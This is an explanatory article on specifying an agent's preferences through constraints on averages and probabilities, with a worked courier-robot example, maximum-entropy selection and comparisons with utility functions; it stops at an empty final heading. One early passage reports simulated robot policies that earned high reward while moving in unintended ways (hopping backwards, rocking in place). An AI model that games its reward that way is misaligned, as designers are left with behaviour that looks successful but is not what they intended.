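# Specifying an agent's preferences by constraints on averages and probabilities instead of a full utility function

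## What does it mean to specify preferences by moments?

Designers usually specify what an artificial agent should aim for with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. A designer who cannot write such a function can instead specify preferences by moments, stating what the averages of a few measurable quantities should be or how often certain events should happen. For instance, a delivery should take 16 minutes on average, or half of the biographies that a program writes should be about women. Statisticians call these averages moments. Planning, control theory, operations research and work on language models all have methods for acting on such partial specifications.

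### Why a full utility function is hard to write

A utility function has to put everything that matters on a single scale. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what one for a self-driving car might have to cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and the climate. The designer must measure each of these and decide how they trade off, such as how much extra collision risk to accept to save a minute. Anything the designer forgets counts for nothing, which is also true of constraints. In practice people fall back on rules of thumb. Of the 19 publications on learned driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used rewards for habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the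 lane. One used a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, break reward design into steps that a non-expert could follow. The designer lists the objectives of a task, asks why each one matters until only fundamental ones remain, and finds something measurable to stand in for each, such as trip duration in seconds. Finally, the designer chooses between pairs of hypothetical trips until only a narrow range of weights is consistent with the choices. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of terms, but the designer still has to know which quantities matter and be able to answer every question about trade-offs.

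Language models can now do much of the work of writing reward functions, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. The same study also shows that a policy can score well on a written reward without behaving as intended. On simulated humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, but the two authors who watched the recordings judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted controllers reached comparable scores by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes further, calling it "effectively impossible" to capture complex human values in a single reward function.

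An average or a frequency takes less knowledge to state than a full utility function. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained agents like those in video games. One agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. To get this behaviour from a reward function, a designer has to find a penalty weight for each requirement. The researchers tried seven values for each weight. When the marker was the only requirement, every value produced an agent that met it. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and still navigated well. With three, none of the 343 combinations did.

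A designer who can state the frequencies directly writes down 0.90 and 0.99, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. A finer grid might have found more solutions, though, and the grid search measures only how hard the weights are to find, not how easily people can name the right frequencies. Roy and colleagues also kept an ordinary reward for reaching the goal, so their constraints replaced only part of the reward function.

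### Policies, features and constraints

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert's example is a thermostat that turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour. The thermostat might get 1 for every step on which the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 for every other step. The sum of the rewards over a whole course of behaviour is the utility of that course, and the agent maximises expected utility.

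A feature is any number that one can compute from an outcome or from a course of behaviour: delivery time, the cost of a basket of shopping, the length of a text. To get its expected value under a policy, multiply the feature's value for each outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results:

E[f] = Σ p(x) f(x)

Here x runs over the outcomes, p(x) is the probability of x under the policy, and f(x) is the feature. A moment constraint requires E[f] to equal a target or to lie in a given range.

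A required probability is a moment constraint on a feature that takes only the values 0 and 1. Let f(x) be 1 if some event happens in outcome x, and 0 if it does not. Each outcome with the event adds its own probability to E[f], and the others add nothing, so E[f] is the probability of the event. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) uses two such features for a language model. One is 1 when a text is about sports, with a required mean of 1.0. The other is 1 when a text mentions a female character, with a required mean of 0.5. The sports requirement applies to each text, because any text on another subject with nonzero probability would pull the mean below 1. The 0.5 requirement applies to the model's output as a whole, so no single text can satisfy or violate it.

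The designer also has to say what the average is taken over. In the lava example, the 99% is a share of time steps. An agent can stay off the lava on 99% of its steps and still touch it once in every hundred-step run, which would be a poor result if the designer wanted 99% of runs to avoid the lava entirely.

If the thermostat's feature were used as a reward, the agent would have a reason to push the share of comfortable steps as high as possible. A constraint instead requires the designer to name a level, say 95%, which the agent has no reason to exceed. A constraint can also use a quantity that nobody wants more of. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the example of an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The constraints link three features. The numbers of apples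 and oranges must add up to ten, so more fruit would be as wrong as less, and the total cost in euros must not exceed the number of pieces.

### One instruction for a courier

Take a courier robot with three routes, which take 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Its designer has given it one instruction: the mean delivery time must be 16 minutes. The robot makes a single decision per delivery, so its policy is just three probabilities, p₁ for the short route, p₂ for the middle one and p₃ for the long one. They add up to 1, and the instruction supplies a second equation:

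10p₁ + 20p₂ + 30p₃ = 16

Subtracting ten times the first equation from the second gives 10p₂ + 20p₃ = 6, so p₂ = 0.6 − 2p₃ and p₁ = 0.4 + p₃. The share of 30-minute trips, p₃, therefore determines the other two shares. It can range only from 0 to 0.3, because p₂ would be negative if p₃ were any larger.

| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 16 |
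| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 16 |

The feasible set contains all policies that satisfy the constraints and that the environment permits. Here it is the line segment from (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0.7, 0, 0.3), which includes every mix between the rows of the table. Along it, the share of parcels the robot sends by the long route rises from zero to three in ten. No delivery lasts 16 minutes, and a robot that always took the same route would violate the instruction. Mixing is common in constrained problems. Roy and colleagues note that an agent that only maximises a reward can do so without randomising, but an agent under constraints may have to randomise.

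The three route probabilities must satisfy two equations, which leaves one degree of freedom. A fourth route would leave two. A language model chooses among a vast number of possible texts, and a constraint on the mean of one feature removes only one degree of freedom. Adding constraints shrinks the set of allowed mixes. If the designer also required that at most one delivery in ten take 30 minutes, only the mixes from (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) would remain. Some targets are impossible, such as a mean of 9 minutes for this robot. Dima and colleagues therefore first work out which expected totals the environment allows, then check whether any of them meets the instruction.

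When many policies satisfy the constraints, the agent needs another rule for choosing one, such as staying as close as possible to a default behaviour.

### Behaviour, utilities and demonstrations

The courier's instruction constrains what the robot does. The designer knows the feature values (10, 20 and 30), and the robot has to find the probabilities. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, argue that many aspects of desired behaviour are more naturally expressed as constraints than as rewards. Their general form requires the expected values of several measurements to lie in a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A mixture of two acceptable policies is therefore also acceptable, because its expected values lie on the line between theirs.

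The unknown part of an expected value can also be the numbers being averaged, instead of their probabilities. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, assume that a person has an unknown utility function u and learn about it by offering choices between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. Suppose the person waiting for the parcel likes 10 minutes best and 30 minutes least. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can set u(10) = 1 and u(30) = 0, which leaves u(20) unknown. We then offer a choice between a guaranteed 20-minute delivery and a gamble with a 70% chance of 10 minutes and a 30% chance of 30. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7, so if the person takes the guaranteed delivery, u(20) must be at least 0.7.

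Each answer is a constraint on the utility function, and usually many utility functions satisfy it. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) calls conditions of this type "moment-type preference elicitation" and combines them with general requirements on the shape of the function. The mix (0.7, 0, 0.3) appears in both settings. The robot may follow it as a policy on real deliveries, whereas for the recipient it is only one of the two options in a question, and no parcel has to be sent that way.

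Targets can also come from observing someone's behavior. Suppose a human courier made ten deliveries, four by the short route and six by the middle one, with a mean time of 16 minutes. If a robot must match this mean, its feasible set is the same as before, and still includes the policy that sends three parcels in ten by a route the human never used. A constraint on the actions would be tighter. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the general form of this constraint, which requires the frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state to lie within a small distance of the demonstrator's. Both kinds of target are estimates, and ten trips are a small sample. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same kind of data to infer a reward function.

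All such specifications are partial because they state only part of the preferences. This differs from the "lower partial moment" in finance, which averages how far returns fall short of a chosen target, though that shortfall can serve as a feature.

### Unstated preferences and missing ones

The courier's designer has not said whether (0.4, 0.6, 0) is better or worse than (0.7, 0, 0.3). If the designer has a view but has not stated it, the preferences are incompletely specified. If the designer would have no view even after stating everything there is to state, the preferences are incomplete. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, contrast these as "absence of knowledge" and "knowledge of absence".

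A single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) restates the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which says that preferences over gambles fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent means judging the options equally good, which is different from being unable to compare them. An extra hundred euros would settle the choice between two jobs for someone who is indifferent, but it may not help someone who cannot compare them.

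*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) describes a consumer who would gladly gain an apple and an orange but has no ranking between keeping what they have and giving up two oranges for four apples. As early as 1962, the economist Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires such a person to rank the two options.

For the person waiting for the parcel, the difference depends on u(20). The mix (0.4, 0.6, 0) has an expected utility of 0.4 + 0.6u(20), and the mix (0.7, 0, 0.3) has 0.7, so the first mix, which avoids the long route, is better exactly when u(20) is above 0.5. If the recipient's preferences are complete, u(20) has some value, and one well-chosen question may settle which mix is better, although the mean of 16 can't. Chen and colleagues assume that a true utility function exists and stays fixed while they ask questions. Under that assumption, and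 some conditions on the function's shape, they prove that their questions eventually identify it. If the recipient has no ranking, more questions will produce either no answers or answers that depend on how the questions are asked.

There is evidence that people's answers depend on how they are asked. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. Asked to choose, 48% of 104 people took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people were shown the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up only 12% of the time. Whether this shows incompleteness depends on what one means by a preference. Cailloux and Destercke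 define it as an attraction that stays the same when irrelevant details change, and by that definition many people had no preference between the programmes. One could also argue that they did have a preference, and that at least one of the two methods measured it badly.

Whether a designer's preferences are complete also affects what we can infer from their reports. Suppose the designer compares three policies and reports that neither of the others is better than (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If the designer has a complete ranking without ties, this policy is their favourite. If their preferences may be incomplete, the report shows only that neither alternative is better, and the designer might have said the same about another of the three. A moment constraint doesn't assume either case, because it separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones without ranking the acceptable ones, though the robot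 still has to choose a route for the next parcel.

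## How does the agent choose among the behaviours the constraints allow?

A common way to choose among the mixes the courier's instruction allows is to give the agent a default policy and let it depart from it only as far as the constraints require. This default is called the base distribution, written a(x). For a courier it might be last year's habits, and for a language model it is the text the model would write without the constraints. A designer with no default in mind can use a uniform base, which gives every outcome the same probability.

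### Minimum-KL selection

To stay close to the base, the agent needs a measure of distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖a) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / a(x))

The KL divergence of p from the default a is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is infinite if p gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under a, so an agent that keeps the divergence finite never does anything its default excludes. Minimum-KL selection picks the feasible distribution with the smallest divergence from the default.

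Let φ(x) be the list of feature values for outcome x, and μ the list of targets. The agent minimises KL(p‖a) on two conditions: the expected value of φ must equal μ, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each condition, λ to the first and ν to the second, and combines everything in one expression:

L = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / a(x)) − λ·(Σ p(x) φ(x) − μ) − ν(Σ p(x) − 1)

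At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each p(x) is zero:

ln(p(x) / a(x)) + 1 − λ·φ(x) − ν = 0

Solving for p(x) gives a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) times a constant, which is the same for every outcome. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the constant must be 1/Z(λ):

p(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = Σ a(x) exp(λ·φ(x))

The agent therefore reweights its default distribution. Outcomes with more of a feature become more likely if that feature's multiplier is positive and less likely if it is negative. Statisticians call distributions of this form an exponential family. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, uses an identity that resembles Pythagoras's theorem to prove, without calculus, that no other distribution with the required means is as close to the default.

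The formula still contains the unknown λ. To find it, the agent solves what mathematicians call the dual problem, which is to choose λ so as to maximise

λ·μ − ln Z(λ)

The slope of this expression is the target minus the mean that the current λ produces, so it is zero exactly when the constraint holds. The expression is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one. Its maximum equals the smallest KL divergence that the constraint allows. The search has one unknown per feature, regardless of the number of outcomes. For a language model, though, even estimating the mean is hard.

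### The courier's answer

With a uniform base, the courier starts with a probability of one third for each route, which gives a mean of 20 minutes. That is too slow, so λ must be negative. Setting λ = −0.06 lowers the mean to 16.22 minutes, and λ = −0.064 lowers it to 16.00.

There is also an exact solution. Let r = exp(10λ), the factor by which a route's probability changes for every ten extra minutes. The three probabilities are in the ratio 1 : r : r², and a mean of 16 requires 7r² + 2r − 3 = 0. The positive solution is r ≈ 0.527, which gives

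p ≈ (0.554, 0.292, 0.154)

The robot sends about 15 parcels in 100 by the long route. Its policy is 0.124 nats from the base, compared with 0.155 for (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), 0.426 for (0.4, 0.6, 0) and 0.488 for (0.7, 0, 0.3). The multiplier acts as an implied reward of −0.064 per minute.

### When there is exactly one answer

The courier can meet any target strictly between 10 and 30 minutes with a finite multiplier. More generally, Dymetman proves that when the number of outcomes is finite, a suitable λ exists whenever the target lies in the interior of the set of averages that some distribution can produce.

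A mean of exactly 10 minutes lies on the edge of that set. The robot can achieve it only by always taking the short route, but the formula gives every route some probability at any finite λ, so λ would have to fall without limit. In general, according to *FIDE* (2026), the closest distribution still exists on an edge but gives some outcomes zero probability, which no finite multiplier can do. Beyond the edge, no distribution meets the constraint. Any requirement that something always or never happen lies on the edge, including Khalifa and colleagues' requirement that every text be about sports.

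Only one allowed policy is closest to the base, because the feasible set is convex and the KL divergence is strictly convex. If two different policies were equally close, a half-and-half mixture of them would also satisfy the constraints and would be closer than either. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states that, for more general sets, a closest distribution exists if the set is closed and is unique if the set is convex. The multipliers need not be unique. If a designer lists delivery time once in minutes and again in seconds, many pairs of multipliers produce the same policy.

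Designers often want a limit instead of an exact average. Ishwar and Moulin show in *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution* that, under maximum entropy, the multiplier of an upper limit can only push the average down, and that it is zero if the average is already below the limit. "At most 16 minutes" gives the courier the same policy as "exactly 16", because the default of 20 is too slow. "At most 25 minutes" leaves the default unchanged. Ishwar and Moulin also warn that a maximum-entropy distribution need not exist when outcomes have no bounds. For example, if an outcome can be any real number and only its mean is constrained, a wider spread always gives more entropy.

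### Arguments for the rule

Most arguments for minimum-KL selection are about the case where the base distribution a is uniform. With n outcomes, KL(p‖a) then equals ln n − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. Since n is fixed, minimising the divergence maximises the entropy.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed maximum entropy in 1957 as a way to infer probabilities from averages. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) explains that he favoured the maximum entropy distribution because it adds the least possible information beyond the constraints. The mix (0.4, 0.6, 0), for example, adds information by ruling out the long route, although the instruction doesn't exclude it.

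Jaynes also had a counting argument. Among sequences of 100 deliveries that average 16 minutes, those that use the three routes 55, 30 and 15 times outnumber those that use them 40, 60 and 0 times by about 1.5 trillion to one. Grove, Halpern and Koller, in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, prove a general version for facts about individuals, such as which patients have jaundice. They suspect that entropy has no role once the facts include relations, such as who infected whom. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, objects that we can't learn how probable each sequence is by counting them. The counting argument is even weaker for a robot, because the robot chooses which sequence to produce.

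Shore and Johnson tried in 1980 to derive the maximum entropy rule from conditions that any consistent method of inference should satisfy. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) explains two of these conditions. Subset independence requires that treating separate groups of outcomes one at a time give the same result as treating them all together. System independence requires the same for independent systems with separate constraints. Shore and Johnson concluded that only maximum entropy satisfies all their conditions.

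Jos Uffink later found a gap in their proof. According to *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026), Shore and Johnson treated two systems as independent even when nothing guaranteed that they were. Without that assumption, the conditions allow a family of entropies. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) describes the long debate that followed, in which Pressé and collaborators argued that the other entropies can introduce biases that the data do not support. Under Shore and Johnson's assumption, two couriers with separate instructions choose their routes independently, so both take the long route about 2.4% of the time. Independence may be a sensible default, but a designer who cares about both couriers being late at once should add a constraint.

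A third argument comes from game theory. A forecaster must give a probability for each of the courier's routes, knowing only that the true mix averages 16 minutes. The penalty is log loss, −ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the route x that the courier took. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that the maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast that minimises the worst-case expected loss.

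The proof is short for constraints on averages. The log of the maximum-entropy probability is a linear function of delivery time, so the expected log loss of the maximum-entropy forecast depends only on the mean time, which is 16 for every feasible mix. Its losses for the three routes are 0.591, 1.231 and 1.871, and they average 0.975 whether the true mix is (0.4, 0.6, 0) or (0.7, 0, 0.3). Any other forecast has an expected loss above 0.975 if the true mix is the maximum-entropy one, because the true distribution is always the best forecast under log loss. No other forecast therefore has a worst-case expected loss as low as 0.975. For example, the forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has an expected loss of 1.176 if the true mix is (0.7, 0, 0.3).

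### A rule for beliefs, used for action

Log loss is the right measure for some tasks, such as data compression, where it corresponds to the length of the code for x. But a person waiting for a parcel cares about when it arrives, not how well anyone predicted the route. Suppose this person has u(10) = 1 and u(30) = 0, as before, and u(20) = 0.9. The maximum-entropy mix is then worth 0.82 to them, and (0.4, 0.6, 0) is worth 0.94. The guarantee about log loss does not apply to this difference.

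Other losses lead to other mixes. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss has its own version of entropy. For the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the forecast, the entropy is 1 − Σ p(x)², and maximising it gives the courier the mix (0.533, 0.333, 0.133). For a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess, the entropy is 1 minus the largest probability, and the mix is (0.467, 0.467, 0.067). The share of long trips falls from 15% to 7% under the same instruction. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy, and they point out that worst-case methods have problems of their own.

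A deeper mismatch is that the robot picks its own route, whereas somebody else picks it in the forecasting game. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (Giordano, 2026) describes agents who choose a belief as if playing a "fictitious" forecasting game and then use that belief in a real one.

One reply is that the rule also protects against mistakes in the reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) notes that earlier results covered only prediction under log loss, and proves that an agent that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises its worst-case reward over a certain class of reward functions. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends this to KL divergence from any base. It treats staying close to the base as equivalent to playing against an adversary who can alter the reward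 within limits.

The courier robot's policy fits this description. It is the policy an agent would choose if the agent earned −0.064 per minute and lost one unit of reward for each nat of divergence from its default policy. The adversary hurts the robot most by lowering the reward for the short route, which the robot takes more often than its default policy does, and raising the reward for the other two. All three routes then earn −1.148, so the robot cannot do better by changing how often it takes each one.

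However, the divergence and the base determine the limits on the adversary, regardless of what the designer forgot. Under KL divergence, the adversary can lower the reward of one route only by raising another's. The covered mistakes therefore do not include a hidden danger on the long route that leaves the other routes unchanged. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) also acknowledges that the set of covered mistakes is not always simple, and that someone still has to choose how much weight entropy gets.

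A simpler defence, which doesn't involve beliefs, is that staying close to the default policy is cautious if people have watched that policy for years and found it acceptable. This defence doesn't apply to a default without such a record, such as a uniform distribution over routes.

### How outcomes are divided

Suppose an updated map lists the long route as two routes, one along each bank of a river, both taking 30 minutes. A uniform base now gives each of the four entries a probability of 1/4. The mix changes to (0.584, 0.232, 0.184), where the last figure covers both banks. The robot therefore makes more long trips, even though the streets and the instruction are the same.

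This is an old complaint about maximum entropy. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives an example in which the probability that something is a bird is 1/2 or 2/3, depending on how one describes the possible states. *Measure Selection* (2013) explains that adding variables that do not appear in the constraints does not change the answer, but redescribing the same outcomes can change it.

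Whoever writes the list of outcomes can exploit this. In Giordano's model, a designer reveals only some averages of a random process, and the other players fill in the rest with maximum entropy or a similar rule. The designer mainly influences them by splitting messages into equivalent copies. If there is only one other player, and the prior probabilities and payoffs are rational numbers, the designer can make that player take any action that would be best under some belief that rules nothing out.

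The remedy is to split the base along with the outcome. If the two river banks share the one third that the long route had before, the answer returns to (0.554, 0.292, 0.154). The designer still has to choose the base, and that choice affects the answer. Suppose the robot's default had been to use the three routes 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The default mean would still be 20 minutes, but the same instruction would give (0.457, 0.485, 0.057), with about a third as many long trips. A trained language model already provides a base, though it may have habits that the designer dislikes.

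### Rival rules

Maximin chooses the option whose worst case is best. Pittarelli compares it with maximum entropy in a bet on an object drawn from a container. The object is black with probability 0.7 and otherwise white, and a sphere with probability 0.6 and otherwise a cylinder. Nothing is known about how colour and shape are related. Guessing "white sphere" pays 540 if right and costs 50 if wrong, and no other guess pays more than 10.

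An agent using maximum entropy treats colour and shape as independent. It assigns a white sphere a probability of 0.18 and a bet on one an expected payoff of about 56. But the container may hold no white spheres, in which case the bet always loses 50. An agent using maximin chooses "black cylinder", whose expected payoff is at least 0.1. Pittarelli finds maximin too pessimistic in other cases, such as when it leads the agent to prefer an option worth between 4.8 and 6.0 to one worth between 4.7 and 950.

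Minimax regret is less extreme than maximin. Regret is the difference between what the best option would have yielded and what the chosen option yielded, and the rule minimises the largest possible regret. The courier sets its own probabilities but doesn't know the recipient's u(20), which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Maximin gives (0.7, 0, 0.3), because in the worst case 20 minutes is as bad as 30. Minimax regret gives (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), which is almost the maximum-entropy mix. This match is a coincidence. If we learn that u(20) is at least 0.5, the minimax-regret mix changes to (0.4, 0.6, 0), but the maximum-entropy mix stays the same.

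In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Partially Identified Problems*, Golan and Perloff (2025) compared maximum entropy with minimax regret in simulations where the data allowed a range of answers. In the first set, some yes-or-no outcomes were missing, so the data gave only an interval for the mean. Both rules gave the midpoint, with differences only from rounding.

The second set involved choosing one of two treatments for a whole population without knowing how each person would have fared under the other. Golan and Perloff compared maximum entropy with an approximation to minimax regret that is designed for very large samples, but their samples had only 25 to 100 people. Maximum entropy had the lower maximum regret in 38 of 40 settings, and the largest gap was 0.28 against 0.40. This was possible only because they used an approximation, since exact minimax regret has the lowest maximum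 regret by definition.

In the third set, a six-sided version of the courier's problem, each method had to infer the probabilities of a die's faces from the mean, and sometimes also the variance. Shannon entropy had a lower maximum regret than least squares, empirical likelihood and another entropy in six of seven experiments. However, Golan and Perloff calculated regret by assuming that each of the four methods in turn was correct and measuring how far the others were from it, which favours the method nearest the middle of the group.

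Golan and Perloff say they do not know whether their results hold more generally. None of the three sets has constraints on the decision-maker's own behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about agents like the courier. Maximum entropy does have the practical advantage of needing only one multiplier per constraint, whereas finding the maximum regret can require searching a very large set of possible states.

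Dima and colleagues use a separate safety criterion instead. Their agent has an aspiration, a convex set in which its expected totals should fall. It meets the aspiration first, then uses any remaining freedom to behave more conservatively. If the criterion were to keep delivery times predictable, the courier would choose (0.4, 0.6, 0), which has a variance of 24 square minutes, compared with 55 for the maximum-entropy mix. However, the designer has to think of the right criterion, and Dima and colleagues describe theirs as heuristic.

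## Could a utility function say the same thing?

A utility function can lead to nearly the same behaviour as a limit on one average, but it cannot express a preference for an exact average, because that preference conflicts with one of the axioms that utility functions are based on.

### Where the axioms fail

Besides completeness, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are transitivity, independence and continuity. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that a preference between A and B stays the same when we mix each with a third gamble C in the same proportion. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C is as good as B.

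Suppose half of a program's biographies should be about women. Always writing about women fails, and so does never writing about them, but tossing a fair coin for each biography succeeds. Under any utility function over single biographies, the coin toss is worth the average of the other two policies, so it can't be better than both.

The requirement conflicts with independence. By completeness, one of the two failing policies is at least as good as the other. Suppose it is "always", and mix both policies half-and-half with "always". Then "always" is unchanged, and "never" becomes the coin toss. Independence therefore requires "always" to be at least as good as the coin toss, although only the coin toss meets the requirement. If "never" is better, mixing both policies with "never" gives the same contradiction.

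Limits can also break the axioms when the agent has something else to optimise, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. In a version for the courier, the short route now has a toll and costs €3, the other two routes cost €1, and the designer wants the cheapest policy that averages at most 16 minutes.

| Policy | Mean time | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 10 | €3.00 |
| Half short, half middle | 15 | €2.00 |
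| 40% short, 60% middle | 16 | €1.80 |
| Always middle | 20 | €1.00 |

The designer prefers "always short" to "always middle" because "always middle" is too slow. The preference reverses when each policy is mixed half-and-half with "always short", because the mix that includes "always middle" averages 15 minutes, which is within the 16-minute limit, and costs a euro less. Continuity fails too. The designer ranks the 40/60 policy above "always short" and "always short" above "always middle". But adding even a few middle trips to the 40/60 policy pushes its mean above 16 minutes, so no mix of the best and worst policies is exactly as good as "always short".

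A requirement that something never happen can violate independence but still satisfy a weaker condition. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) replaces independence with consistency, under which mixing a third gamble into both options may turn a preference into a tie but may not reverse it. The paper proves that complete, transitive and consistent preferences always have an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, even if no reward function expresses them. One of its examples is a person who ranks any gamble with some chance of a disaster below every gamble with none. The preference for an even split of biographies violates both independence and consistency.

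### What a utility function can express

A lower bound on one average is a threshold on an expected utility. If a biography has utility 1 when it is about a woman and 0 otherwise, "at least half of biographies are about women" means an expected utility of at least 0.5. An agent that maximised this utility would write only about women. "Exactly half" needs a second threshold on the opposite utility, and no single utility function can express both thresholds.

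Multipliers can also combine an objective and several constraints into one reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that with the right multipliers, every policy that is optimal under the constraints also maximises the combined reward. For the courier with the toll, the right multiplier is −€0.20 per minute. The short route then earns −3 − 2 = −5, the middle route −1 − 4 = −5, and the long route −1 − 6 = −7. The 40/60 policy earns −5, the maximum.

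### Why maximising that reward is not enough

The policy "always middle" also earns −5, but it breaks the time limit. Adjusting the multiplier doesn't help, because no value gives the robot a reason to choose the 40/60 mix over both routes. At −€0.19 per minute the middle route is strictly best, and at −€0.21 the short route is.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that choosing the right weights for a combined reward is sufficient "the scalarization fallacy". (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent acting over many steps.) Maximising a fixed reward never requires randomising. So if only randomising policies solve the constrained problem, then even with the right weights they must tie on the combined reward with a policy that doesn't solve it. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent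 who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins equally often on average, but only the even mix gives the opponent nothing to exploit.

Sometimes every policy can tie. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it has to move to a site, and from a site it can stay or return. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. Suppose instead that the agent maximizes a reward, where time at the base earns 1 and time at each site earns that site's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends only half its time at the two sites together, less than the required two thirds. If one site has the larger multiplier and it is above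 1, the agent never leaves that site. If both multipliers equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so maximizing it doesn't determine what the agent should do.

The agent therefore needs something besides the reward. It can randomise in the right proportions, and according to Szepesvári, a problem with n constraints never requires randomising in more than n states. He adds that randomisation is hard to defend to customers, or in a self-driving car, where people want decisions that someone can explain and answer for. But the best policy without randomisation can be much worse than the best randomised one, and even finding out whether any such policy satisfies the constraints is computationally hard in general.

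A KL term also removes the ties, so only one policy is best. Without it, the courier without tolls would maximize the implied reward of −0.064 per minute by sending every parcel by the short route, with a mean of 10 minutes instead of 16. But with the KL term, the objective is no longer an expected utility over outcomes, because the penalty on an outcome depends on how probable the policy makes it.

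*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) keeps an ordinary reward but lets the agent see its accumulated costs, and penalises each run that exceeds a limit. If the penalties are heavy enough, every optimal policy also satisfies the limits on average. This can be wasteful. A courier penalised heavily for every trip over 16 minutes would always take the toll road, at €3 per parcel instead of €1.80.

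### Fixing the price or fixing the average

A utility function fixes the value of a minute and the average time follows from it, whereas a moment constraint fixes the average time and the value of a minute follows. The two can agree under current circumstances but differ when those circumstances change.

Suppose the toll rises until the short route costs €30. A courier with the 16-minute limit still sends 40% of its parcels by that route, at a mean cost of €12.60, and the implied price of a minute rises from €0.20 to €2.90. A courier with a utility function that values a minute at €0.20 switches to the middle route. If the short route closes, no policy can meet the limit, but the utility function still ranks the remaining routes.

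Which behaviour is better depends on what the designer knows. A designer who has promised customers a 16-minute average knows the limit but would have to guess the price of a minute, whereas one who knows that a minute is worth 20 cents should specify that price. A designer can also combine a limit with a price by charging a fixed amount, say €1, for each minute by which the mean exceeds 16. The courier then keeps to the limit at the old toll and exceeds it at the new one.

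### The reward hypothesis

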